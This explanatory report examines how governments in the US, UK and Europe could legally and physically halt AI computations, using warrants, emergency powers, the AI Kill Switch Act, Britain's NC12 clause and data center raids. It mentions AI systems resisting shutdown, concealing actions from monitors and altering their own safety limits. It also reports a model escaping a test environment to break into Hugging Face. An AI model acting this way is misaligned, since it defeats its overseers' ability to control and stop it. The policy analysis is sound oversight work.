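Under federal law, a judge issues a warrant on probable cause for email and other stored customer data, but the officer typically sends it to the provider, whose staff extract the data, and no officer has to be present. While the warrant is pending, investigators can require the provider to preserve what it has for 90 days and can renew that demand once. The government generally has to reimburse the provider's reasonable costs of finding and copying the data. Carpathia could not point to a comparable rule for the space its servers took up after a physical search.

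These demands disturb other customers much less than a raid does, and since 2018 they have also covered data that a US provider controls on servers abroad. But they do not stop a computation, and they work only if the provider is honest and technically able to comply. Carpathia, for example, could not have opened the Megaupload files.

Officers sometimes need the company's technical help during a search. The All Writs Act, which dates to 1789, lets federal courts issue orders that are necessary or appropriate to support their jurisdiction. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the FBI had permission to record the numbers dialed from two telephones in a gambling investigation, but the company refused to provide the lines agents needed to do this unobtrusively. The Supreme Court upheld an order to help because the company was closely enough connected to the matter, the burden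 was small, the company would be paid, and the FBI could not do the recording without its help.

By that standard a judge could probably order a data center operator to open a cage, identify a rack or keep the cooling system running while officers work. Courts have not settled whether a judge could order a company to build something new. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable security features on an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple resisted, and the government dropped the case after it found another way into the phone. That same month a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused a similar request, partly because Congress had considered granting such a power and had not done so. An order to write a program that safely halts a developer's training software would raise the same dispute. An All Writs order must also support a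 valid warrant or pending case, because the Act does not supply one.

### Restraining orders and forfeiture

A temporary restraining order is a short-lived civil order to do or stop doing something. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue one before the other side is heard if sworn facts show that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise occur. An order issued this way lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. To get a longer preliminary injunction, the applicant must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, and that fairness and the public interest favor the injunction. Companies have used such orders to have hosts disconnected from the internet.

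Restraining orders deal with future harm, so in that respect they suit a dangerous computation better than warrants do. They bind the parties, their employees and agents, and others who knowingly act with them. However, an order to stop does not authorize officers to enter a data center and take its machines. If the developer disobeys, the usual next step is a contempt hearing, which could take longer than the computation.

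Congress has created some civil orders that look more like a raid. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company whose trade secret has been stolen can ask a judge, without notice to the other side, to have federal officers seize property to stop the secret from spreading. The company must show that the other side would evade an ordinary restraining order. The court keeps the seized material and must hold a hearing within seven days. Until then, it must forbid connecting any seized storage device to a network unless both sides agree. The order must also minimize disruption to uninvolved third parties' businesses. An AI developer could try this against someone who had stolen its model weights, but it would have to show that the accused person actually possesses both the secret and the property to be seized, which may be hard if the thief rents servers from somebody else.

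Forfeiture takes away ownership as well as possession. In criminal forfeiture, a convicted defendant loses property connected with the crime. In civil forfeiture, the government sues the property itself, so it needs no conviction. In either kind, officials can often seize movable property at the start, with a warrant based on probable cause, before a court decides who owns it. If the government claims in a civil case that someone used the property to commit a crime, it must prove a substantial connection between the property and the crime.

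Civil forfeiture is difficult at most data centers because the culprit doesn't own the equipment. The law protects owners who did not know about the illegal use, or who did what they reasonably could to stop it once they knew. A cloud provider whose tenant misused 10,000 processors would normally qualify for this protection. An owner can also ask for early release of seized property if losing it would prevent a business from functioning.

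Civil forfeiture law protects the building more strongly than the machines. The government generally cannot seize land or buildings, or evict the occupants, until a court has ordered the forfeiture. To seize them earlier, the government needs either a hearing with notice to the owner or a judge's finding that an emergency leaves no time for one. Officials who wanted to hold an entire campus under ordinary forfeiture law would therefore have to plan for a lawsuit.

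### What if the training run breaks no law?

Officials might believe that a company is training a dangerous model even though the company bought its chips legally, uses its training data lawfully and has violated no statute.

| Legal tool | What officials must show | The difficulty with a lawful run |
|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | Probable cause to expect evidence, contraband or tools of a crime | There is no crime |
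| Subpoena or stored-data demand | A connection to an authorized investigation | It may produce records but stops nothing |
| Restraining order | A legal claim and imminent, irreparable harm | Officials need a claim that doesn't depend on a broken statute |
| Forfeiture | A link between the property and a listed offense | There is no offense |
| All Writs order | A warrant or court case that needs support | There is nothing to support |
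| Inspection warrant | A statute that lets an agency inspect such sites | It lets officials look but not necessarily take or halt anything |

A restraining order has the best chance of these options, though still a poor one. Courts have sometimes let governments act against a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or rights, without proof of a crime. The Supreme Court upheld an injunction against leaders of a railroad strike in *In re Debs* (1895), although no statute expressly authorized the federal government's suit. Lawyers could try to extend that reasoning to a training run, but they would have to persuade a judge that the harm was imminent even though experts would probably disagree about whether it would happen at all.

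Officials can get an inspection warrant without suspecting a crime. The Supreme Court held in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) that housing inspectors need a warrant if the occupant refuses entry, but that they can get one by showing that the inspection follows reasonable standards, even if they don't suspect a violation in that particular home. The Court applied similar reasoning to workplace safety inspections in 1978. An agency could inspect data centers this way only if legislators had first given it the power.

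Police may also enter without a warrant to prevent serious injury. In *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), the Supreme Court approved an entry by officers who saw a fight through a kitchen window. This exception would more plausibly cover an AI agent that is disrupting hospital computers at that moment than a training run whose danger is months away. Even then, police could do only what the emergency requires.

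A dangerous run might well involve some crime, such as stealing weights, obtaining chips in breach of export controls or lying to a regulator. Courts generally ask whether the facts justified a search and ignore the officers' private motives, so prosecutors who mainly wanted to stop the run could still rely on a lesser offense. However, the offense would limit what officers could take. A warrant for evidence of false statements would cover emails and reports but would be a poor basis for removing 100,000 processors. If the chips were illegal exports or stolen goods, officers could take them, which would also stop the run.

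The hardest case is an AI agent that breaks into computers on its own initiative. Hacking statutes require a person who acted knowingly or intentionally, and there may be no such person. Officials could probably still get a first warrant, because probable cause does not require them to name a culprit, and a few hundred break-ins traced to one rack are normally evidence that a person is responsible. If they later concluded that nobody had intended the break-ins, they would have a weaker basis for keeping the machines. Legislators could address this with an emergency statute.

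### When the machines are in another country

A US warrant does not authorize agents to enter a building in another country. They generally need that country's consent, which they seek through mutual legal assistance. The Justice Department sends a request under a treaty, and the other country's police carry it out under their own law. Canadian police removed Megaupload's servers in Toronto through this process.

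A case from October 2026 shows how such a request can work. Autistici/Inventati (A/I) was an Italian collective, founded in 2001, that gave activists free email and web hosting. On August 26, 2026, the US Treasury designated it a terrorist entity, alleging that its services supported violent antifascist groups. CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider's Server at US Request* reports that the American registry for .org names suspended A/I's domain and that financial companies restricted its accounts. On September 6 the collective announced its closure, which affected about 16,000 email accounts and 10,000 blogs. By then, no one had reported any physical action against its servers.

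On October 13, Amsterdam police took a server from a data center in the city's Science Park. It belonged to A/I, a service that had already shut down. *Police quietly seize left-wing activist server for US government* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the police made no public announcement. In *Amsterdam police seize server belonging to leftist internet service provider A/I* (de Koning, 2026), a police spokesperson said the police simply carry out such requests. Police specialists were making an image of the server. The spokesperson said the image would go "straight to America" and the owners would then get the machine back.

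The image may be of little use. A person involved in winding up A/I told de Koning that the server was encrypted and held nothing that could harm users, and that volunteers had already wiped the drives of A/I's other machines. Monroy (2026), in *Why has the US seized Autistici/Inventati servers in Amsterdam?*, thought the volunteers had probably deleted and overwritten this server's data too. Neither account is proof, but the US had given A/I nearly seven weeks' warning by imposing sanctions first. In the Megaupload case, by contrast, the court kept the indictment secret until the day of the raids.

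The legal basis is less clear than the mechanics. Sanctions are an administrative measure, and Monroy notes that the earlier US terrorist listings of four European groups had no direct effect in the countries where those groups operate. A request for legal assistance, however, normally rests on a criminal investigation. The reports don't identify the suspected crime, but one possibility is the US offense of giving material support to a listed foreign terrorist organization, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The Dutch case number contains 2025, so the request may have come from an investigation that began before the sanctions.

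A trade association for cloud companies demanded to know why the police had agreed. On October 16, two members of the Dutch parliament sent the government written questions about helping the United States seize a European provider's server (Kathmann and El Boujdaini, 2026, *Het faciliteren van het Amerikaanse verzoek om een server van een Europees*). On the same day, two other members asked about the seizure. The justice minister told the second pair on November 6 that he could not answer in the usual time because he was still missing information (Van Weel, 2026, *Uitstel beantwoording vragen van de leden Teunissen en Dobbe over de inbeslagname*).

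According to Waag Futurelab's *Autistici/Inventati dient klaagschrift in bij rechtbank na inbeslagename server* (2026), A/I has also asked the Amsterdam court to declare the seizure unlawful and have the copy destroyed. The collective argues that it had no chance to defend itself against the sanctions, that handing over an entire server is disproportionate, and that the seizure discourages free expression. Other people who suspected that their data was on the server had until October 31 to file their own complaints, which had to be in Dutch but could come from any country. The court scheduled a hearing for December 9, 2026. If the copy has reached the United States by then, a Dutch ruling could be difficult to enforce.

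The request would probably have been harder to carry out at a large AI site. It concerned one server, which was easy to move and which its owner had stopped using. If Dutch police were asked to take thousands of processors from a working data center for a foreign investigation, a Dutch business would bear the costs, and the government might well want to make that decision itself.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty that the United States, the Netherlands and Italy have joined, describes the powers that each member's police should have at home. Article 19 covers seizing a computer or storage device, copying data, preserving its integrity, and making the data inaccessible or removing it from the system. Members must also be able to order someone who knows how a system works to give the information needed for a search. Other articles require members to help one another preserve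 data and carry out searches.

The power to make data inaccessible goes beyond the wording of Rule 41, which mentions only seizing or copying stored data. The treaty's official commentary explains that police could use encryption to do this, and it cites computer viruses and bomb-making instructions as examples of data dangerous enough to justify it. Model weights could also qualify. Officers could lock a copy on a company's own servers without removing the hardware, and the owner could regain access if a court later ruled in its favor. But the convention limits these powers to criminal investigations and proceedings, so, like a US warrant, they are poorly suited to a training run that breaks no law.

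## Could an emergency order to stop an AI system be enforced on site?

A government that wanted to stop a dangerous but lawful AI computation would probably turn to emergency powers. No current US statute clearly lets officials enter a data center for that purpose. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would let the government order a large AI company to shut down a system but would leave enforcement to fines and the courts. In Britain, a clause proposed for another bill would let officials close a data center and turn off its machines. The House of Commons passed that bill without the clause, but members of the House of Lords then revived the clause.

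### Emergency laws already in force

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) underlies most US sanctions. The president first declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The Treasury can then block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, so that nobody may use, move or sell it without a license. If a sanctioned foreign company owned the chips in a US data center, a blocking order would in effect seize them without moving them. The act is hard to apply to an American company's own training run. Even if a foreign lender's stake in the machines counted as a foreign interest, the president would still have to trace the threat to a foreign source.

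A blocking order is only a prohibition, and the Treasury does not send anyone to the building to enforce it. It relies on companies to comply and on penalties if they don't. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Oregon charity Al Haramain, that blocking a US organization's assets is a seizure under the Fourth Amendment and generally needs a warrant. The act does let the president confiscate property, but only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only from foreigners who took part. Judges may also be wary of new uses of the act's general wording, since the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to impose tariffs.

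The Defense Production Act of 1950 is mainly for getting things made. It lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. Government lawyers could argue that the power to allocate facilities lets the president assign a data center's processors to military work, displacing a developer's training run. A judge might see that as a pretext if the military had no real use for the processors. The act also lets officials inspect premises and records to administer it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the act to make developers report large training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

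The original act also let the government requisition equipment and condemn property, but those powers lapsed in 1953. The 1948 military draft law still lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill an order for the armed forces. That provision is meant to keep a plant producing, so it does not help a government that wants to shut one down.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to describing a physical shutdown. If the president proclaims a war or threat of war involving the United States, the government can close any facility for wire communication, remove its equipment or take control of it. Congress added this power in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. A companion power requires only a national emergency, but it covers radio stations rather than the cables that data centers depend on.

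The act's definition of wire communication includes the apparatus that carries signals by cable. This clearly covers a meet-me room. It would cover a hall of processors only if it covered any computer with a cable attached, which would bring in nearly every office in the country. The president would also have to describe the AI system as a threat of war, which would be hard unless a foreign state was behind it.

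### Steel mills and gold mines

A president might act without a statute, as Harry Truman did in 1952. On April 8, hours before a strike that threatened steel supplies during the Korean War, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer did so largely on paper, telling the companies' presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the government. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave the president the power to seize the mills. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes.

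Justice Robert Jackson wrote a separate opinion that courts now treat as the main guide to disputes over presidential power. He wrote that a president's authority is strongest when Congress has approved the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wanted. Seizing a data center to stop a lawful training run would probably fall into the uncertain middle today. If Congress passed an AI shutdown law that provided for orders and fines but not for seizure, a president who seized machines anyway would be closer to Truman's position. Such a law could therefore leave the government with less power to seize machines than it can plausibly claim now.

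The steel companies needed nearly eight weeks to win in court. A district judge refused them an immediate restraining order the day after the takeover, and the Supreme Court ruled for them on June 2. An unlawful seizure of a data center could therefore ruin a training run before a court overturned it.

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Two Supreme Court cases about mines suggest that whether the government owes compensation may depend on whether it takes possession of a business or only orders it to close. In 1943 the government took possession of coal mines to avert a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) the Court made it compensate an owner for the resulting losses. In 1942 the government had ordered nonessential gold mines to close to free miners and equipment for other work. In *United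 States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Court held that the government owed those owners nothing, because officials had never taken possession of the mines or their machinery.

By that reasoning, the government could owe a developer nothing for ordering it to stop, but a great deal for holding its processors. The government could counter with *United States v. Caltex* (1952), in which the Court denied compensation for oil depots that the US Army blew up in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. But that exception covers destruction under immediate military necessity, and idle machines kept under guard while officials decide what to do with them look more like the coal mine.

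### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security issue shutdown orders, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency and in consultation with the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence.

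The bill applies to an organization that operates an AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Developing the system must have taken computing power that would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The organization would have to maintain the ability to stop the system from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

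The secretary can issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
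- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting at its own weights without permission.

The threshold for harm is high, but concealment and unintended goals count as incidents even if nobody is hurt. An incident must always occur before an order can be issued. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, a press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes a power to slow or shut down systems that "can cause catastrophic harm," which is broader than the power in the bill's text. The bill mentions a credible risk of an incident only when describing the graduated controls that the secretary should consider requiring companies to build.

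The press release also presents the bill as a response to two recent events. One was the June order to Anthropic, but the safeguard weakness that prompted that order doesn't fit any of the four kinds of incident. In the other, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill excludes events in structured testing, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that an escape from a test is still part of the test.

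A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the technical records of what the system did. It must also notify users and operators as far as practicable, and confirm to the secretary that it has carried out the order. Preserving the weights keeps evidence and lets the company restore service if the order was a mistake. But the company still has the system, so the government has to make sure nobody is running it.

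Once the company confirms compliance, the secretary must verify it, but can do so through an audit, telemetry or another forensic review instead of an on-site inspection. A company that openly refused to comply would never trigger this duty. The secretary could still investigate and issue subpoenas, but the bill contains no power to force entry, seize machines or take over a site. It also puts no duty on a colocation operator that merely houses the developer's servers.

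Enforcement relies mainly on fines. After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the secretary can fine a company up to $20 million for each day it violates the emergency provisions, and up to $2 million a day for other violations. At the higher rate, a company with annual revenue of $500 million could owe all of it after 25 days. A company with annual revenue of $25 billion could owe 2% of it, which it might accept if it thought the model was valuable enough.

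The secretary can also refer an actual or expected violation to the attorney general, who can ask a federal district court for "appropriate relief." This is the most plausible way the bill could lead to enforcement on site. If the court ordered a shutdown and the company disobeyed, Rule 70 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure could let the judge appoint someone else to carry it out at the company's expense. An engineer could then go to the data center with US marshals. But the government would first have to win the order, then return to the judge and show that the company had ignored it, and the system would keep running in the meantime.

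The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and must obey in the meantime. If the secretary does not decide within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

### Would the bill cover an unreleased model?

The bill as written does not cover a company that trains a powerful model but sells nothing, because it has no outside users and no revenue. It is less clear whether the bill covers an unreleased model at a company that already sells other large AI systems. The model could meet the definition of the technology, which depends on the cost of the computing power used to develop it. But the bill describes a covered company as one that operates, offers and earns money from "such technology", which suggests that the drafters had a product on the market in mind.

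The list of actions also suggests that the bill focuses on deployed systems. Stopping a system from answering, cutting off users and suspending accounts make sense only for a finished model, and only "shut down" could describe halting a training run. The secretary might reply that the list is not exhaustive, since an order "may include" those actions. The bill also requires the secretary to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that. A future rule might cover developers who have not yet released anything, although a court could reject a rule that went too far beyond the bill's focus on deployed systems.

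Even under a broad rule, the requirement that something has already gone wrong would remain. If a model tampered with its monitoring software during training, the secretary could probably call that an incident, because ordinary training is not structured testing. A prediction that the finished model will be dangerous would not be enough, no matter how many experts agreed.

### Britain's "last-resort" clause

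The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill updates general cybersecurity rules. A speaker introducing its measures in the House of Lords on July 14, 2026, said that data centers meeting the bill's thresholds would be regulated as essential services, according to a transcript by the parliamentary information service Westminster Brief. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, had already proposed new clause 12 (NC12) to deal with AI emergencies. Eleven other members backed it, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, along with one independent. The campaign group ControlAI worked with Sobel on the proposal, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

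The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow regulations that let the secretary of state, a senior minister, direct the shutdown of data centers or of AI systems they deploy. If the clause passed, a minister would still have to make those regulations before the power existed.

Before giving a direction, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system has been compromised, that an AI system deployed by a data center caused or contributed to this, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. Such risks include large-scale disruption of essential services and severe harm to human life. The minister would not need a judge's approval, but would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate.

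Unlike the American bill, NC12 deals with the building directly. Data center operators would have to install whatever equipment a shutdown requires, give the minister a secure communication channel and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could resume operations only after reporting on the incident and taking steps to prevent another. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was breaking these rules or might be about to, the minister or a designated person could close the premises, turn off the systems and take any other action necessary to control the risk. An operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or order compensation.

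However, the clause does not separately make it an offense to refuse the shutdown direction. The power to close premises depends on a different offense, breaking the rules on equipment, channels and exercises. An operator that had followed those rules but refused to shut down could therefore argue that officials had no power to enter. The regulations could fix this by adding a duty to obey the direction. They would also need to settle whether officials may force entry and who would keep the cooling running, since the clause covers neither.

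NC12 treats training inconsistently. Its equipment rules cover data centers used for training, but an AI system can cause an emergency under the clause only if a substantial number of people in the UK, or operators of essential services, have access to it. A site that trains unreleased models would therefore need a shutdown mechanism even though those models could not cause such an emergency. The minister might still be able to use the mechanism when a released system elsewhere causes an emergency, because the clause does not expressly limit a direction to the data center responsible.

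### The clause in Parliament

When the Commons debated the bill on June 16, 2026, Sobel argued that having data centers in Britain lets the government regulate them (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, he had named AI and data centers as one of two kinds of national emergency that require long-term planning (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

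NC12, the shutdown clause, never came to a vote. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three votes that day, on a digital sovereignty strategy, a register of hostile states and limits on sharing information with foreign authorities. The government's side won all three by at least 84 votes. The bill then passed without a formal vote and went to the Lords without NC12.

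By late August, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baronesses Kidron and Harding had proposed a revised version, which appears in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It adds duties for companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale and sets a maximum penalty of two years in prison for violations. It also changes the definition of an emergency to include harm from any AI system "operating from data centres," whether or not the public can use it. An unreleased model that broke out of its developer's data center and attacked other computers could therefore qualify. Some of the revised version's cross-references, including those for the notice and compensation safeguards, point to the wrong subsections and would need correction before it became law.

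The three texts would probably produce these results:

| Situation | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 | Lords version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A widely used model disrupts hospitals against its developer's wishes | Covered, if the developer is large enough | Covered, if the risk is catastrophic | Covered, if the risk is catastrophic |
| An unreleased model breaks into hospital computers from its developer's data center | Arguable, and only if the developer already sells large AI systems | Not covered | Covered, if the risk is catastrophic |
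| Experts fear a training run, but nothing has happened | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Clement-Jones also proposed letting the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, set standards for the most advanced systems, inspect their developers and require remedies. This proposal comes closest to covering the last row because it would apply to systems based on what they can do, even if they haven't caused an incident. However, the remedies it lists are suspending or restricting a system's deployment, not stopping its training.

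The government preferred other powers. Its amendments in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let ministers direct certain organizations to remove, disable or modify a supplier's equipment that creates a national security risk. If a data center came under this power, ministers could make it disconnect particular hardware. But the organization would do the work itself, within a reasonable period, and ministers would normally have to consult it and the supplier first. The power would therefore be better suited to removing untrustworthy equipment than to responding to an emergency.

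On October 19 the government proposed a further amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand AI-related security incidents and prevent them from happening again, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and punish refusal. Neither account mentions a power to close a data center. Smith expected Parliament's only real chance to examine the amendment to be on October 26.

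### Arguments for and against a dedicated power

Supporters of the American bill want the government to have a clear procedure before it needs one. Lieu's office quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who points out that no law guarantees developers can shut their systems down. Clement-Jones made a similar case in Britain. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that he called the proposed powers a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure. But his clause would apply only after a compromise had occurred, so it could limit the damage from an attack but not prevent the first one.

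The case for preparation is stronger than the case for the legal power alone. An order is of little use if nobody at the site knows which systems to turn off, in what sequence, or how to tell a genuine order from a fake. NC12's exercises would address this and also help officials who arrived with an ordinary warrant.

If every large data center were required to have shutdown equipment connected to a government channel, an attacker who broke into the channel might be able to shut down many of them at once. In Parliament's June debate, the chair of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy raised a comparable danger, describing Chinese-made buses in Norway and Denmark that contained kill switches. The best reply is that the channel could carry only a verified message to staff, who would then shut the site down by hand. NC12's wording would allow that. Sending officers to the site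 avoids the remote connection but takes longer.

A minister could also abuse the power by exaggerating an emergency to punish a company or silence a service, and a shutdown would do its damage before any court heard the case. The safeguards, which are the seven-day report and the High Court in Britain and the appeals court in the United States, apply after the event. The American company's first appeal is to the official who issued the order. Requiring a judge's approval beforehand, with a short exception for attacks in progress, would protect companies better. It would add some delay, but judges already approve urgent warrants by telephone.

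Other critics doubt that a national power would reach the most important systems. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that emergency powers were a necessary safeguard but solved only half the problem, because Britain relies on foreign technology companies. In the Commons, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, cited the US order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's Fable 5 as an example of that dependence. The Lords version of the clause would apply to AI systems widely available in Britain, wherever they run. But if the machines were in Virginia, British officials would have no premises to close and would need the developer's cooperation or help from the US government.

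## How do officers get in and find the right machines?

Data center operators usually let in officers who have a valid order. Finding the right machines is often harder, because investigators typically start with a customer's name or an internet address, and neither is visible on a row of identical servers. In 2019 German police used more than 600 people to enter a data center in a former military bunker. In two earlier American raids, agents had no reported trouble getting in, but they took equipment that dozens of uninvolved companies depended on.

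### The doors between the street and a server

Operators put several barriers between the street and a server, and fewer people can pass each successive one. The European data center standard, EN 50600, sorts the areas of a site into four protection classes. Class 1 areas are open to the public, or nearly so, and class 2 areas admit all authorized staff and visitors. Only specified people may enter class 3 and class 4 areas unaccompanied, and for class 4 they also need a particular reason to be there. Google says fewer than 1% of its employees will ever enter one of its data centers.

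| Barrier | What it usually consists of | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Fence, vehicle gate, cameras and patrols | The operator's guards |
| Building entrance | A desk where guards check identity documents against a list | Guards, for people on the list |
| Double-door entry | Two doors that cannot both be open at once, often with a fingerprint, hand or iris reader | People enrolled in the access system, and guards in the control room |
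| Server hall | A door with a badge reader | The operator's technicians, and customers with equipment inside |
| Cage or private suite | Mesh walls or a separate room with its own lock | The customer's listed staff, and usually the operator |
| Rack | Locking front and rear doors | The customer, and the operator unless the customer has fitted its own lock |

Barriers vary by site. A colocation facility in a city may occupy a few floors of an office tower, with no fence and a lobby it shares with other tenants. A campus that a technology company built for itself may have no cages, because the company owns every rack.

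A colocation operator's staff can normally take officers to the cage and often into it, since contracts usually let the operator enter for safety and maintenance. But the staff may be unable to open a rack if the hosting company or its customer holds the only key, and the person with that key could be in another country.

Site security also produces records that help an investigation. NIST Special Publication 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls, includes logging entries, escorting visitors, keeping track of keys, and recording equipment that comes in or goes out. Officers can learn from these records who has been in the room recently and whether anyone removed a server before they arrived.

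### When the operator cooperates

When the company cooperates, officers typically show the warrant at the front desk, the guard calls the site manager, and the company's lawyers check that its address and description match the building and the customer. Staff then register the officers as visitors and walk them to the rack.

The operator has good reasons to help. Obstructing a search is a crime, and officers with a guide are less likely to unplug the wrong thing. Besides opening doors, a technician can tell officers which machines share a power supply or a network switch, and therefore what else will stop if they disconnect one.

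Any employee who learns of the search beforehand could warn the customer, who might then delete files remotely. The operator of a colocation facility may also know little about its tenants' machines. The people who could point out the right server often work for the hosting company, and investigators who want secrecy may not have told them about the search.

### When someone wants to keep officers out

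US law lets federal officers break open a door to carry out a warrant if they have announced their authority and purpose and someone has refused to let them in. In *United States v. Ramirez* (1998), the Supreme Court warned that needless destruction of property during a search can violate the Fourth Amendment even if the entry was lawful. At a data center, the main practical problem is delay, because someone inside can wipe a disk or switch off an encrypted machine while officers work on a door.

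German police faced that problem at CyberBunker, a hosting company in Traben-Trarbach. They called it a "bulletproof" hoster, meaning one that shields its customers' crimes from the authorities. Its Dutch owner had acquired the bunker in 2013 from a German military mapping office, according to Data Center Dynamics. DW described a 5,000-square-meter building with iron doors, five floors deep, behind a fence with surveillance cameras. A 2012 property article cited by Data Center Dynamics listed four underground floors reaching down 25 meters, so the fifth was probably at ground level.

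On September 26, 2019, more than 600 police took part in the operation, including GSG 9, the federal police's tactical unit. Other officers carried out searches in the Netherlands, Poland and Luxembourg. The main suspect had been living in the bunker, but none of the suspects was at the data center at the time. Police made the arrests at a local restaurant and in Schwalbach, near Frankfurt. DW reported 13 arrests, but Data Center Dynamics and Krebs on Security (2019) both report seven arrests and a total of 13 people under investigation.

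Arresting the suspects away from the site probably mattered as much as the size of the force, because they were the people best able to lock or erase the servers and they were not there when officers went in. The police had to get into a building designed for war, but apparently no one was defending it.

Johannes Kunz, the regional police chief, called it a huge success that his officers got into the complex at all. He said they had also "cracked the digital protections of the data center," which could refer to electronic locks and alarms, passwords on the servers, or both. According to DW, accessing the servers' contents was a further difficulty, and a prosecutor expected the analysis to take months or years.

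Police probably seized about 400 physical servers. Published counts vary widely but can mostly be reconciled. Police gave a figure of about 200 within about a day, when they could hardly have finished an inventory of five floors, and Krebs on Security wrote "more than 200" two days after the raid. Later accounts put the number at about 400. Data Center Dynamics mentioned reports that the building might hold as many as 2,000 servers, but police certainly didn't take that many. A count also rises if it includes virtual servers, which are programs that behave like separate computers on one machine.

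The case reached a verdict on December 13, 2021, after a trial of more than a year. The Independent (2021) reported that a court in Trier convicted all eight defendants of forming and belonging to a criminal organization. The main defendant received five years and nine months in prison, according to the Daily Herald (2021), and the others' sentences ranged from a one-year suspended sentence to four years and three months. The court acquitted all eight of being accessories to some 250,000 crimes that customers allegedly committed through the servers. In Germany a hosting company is liable for a customer's crime only if prosecutors can prove that it knew of and supported the crime. The Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the verdict in September 2023.

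Even though police had the servers, prosecutors had to drop most of the 227 further cases they opened against customers because they could not identify the suspects, according to Dissent's *Darknet operators of “cyber bunker” convicted and sentenced in Germany* (2021). Rhein-Zeitung's *Warum der Cyberbunker noch immer nicht verkauft ist* (2026) reported that the authorities had still not sold the building seven years after the raid, although 54 parties wanted to buy it.

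Kunz said the owner had equipped the Traben-Trarbach bunker exclusively for illegal purposes, so his officers could treat every server as evidence. At an ordinary data center, they would have had to sort one tenant's machines from another's.

### From an internet address to a metal box

In most searches only one customer is under suspicion, and officers need a chain of records to find its equipment. Network records connect an internet address to a customer's account, and the hosting company's records connect the account to a server's serial number. An asset database then gives the server's rack and its height within the rack, which is commonly divided into 42 units of 1.75 inches each. On site, officers can check the serial number on the machine's label, and many servers have a locator light that an administrator can turn on remotely.

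One wrong entry in these records can lead officers to another customer's machine. Different companies may also hold different parts of the records, as they did for Megaupload's servers in Ashburn.

Officers are less likely to identify the right machine if customers share hardware. A hosting company can run dozens of virtual servers on one physical server, each with its own address and tenant, and officers who remove the physical server take all of them. Administrators can also move a virtual server to different hardware while it is running, so a location that was correct when the judge signed the warrant may be wrong by the time officers arrive. The virtual server's files may be in a separate storage system that serves many other machines. If officers trust the hosting company, they would do better to have it copy only the virtual server they need.

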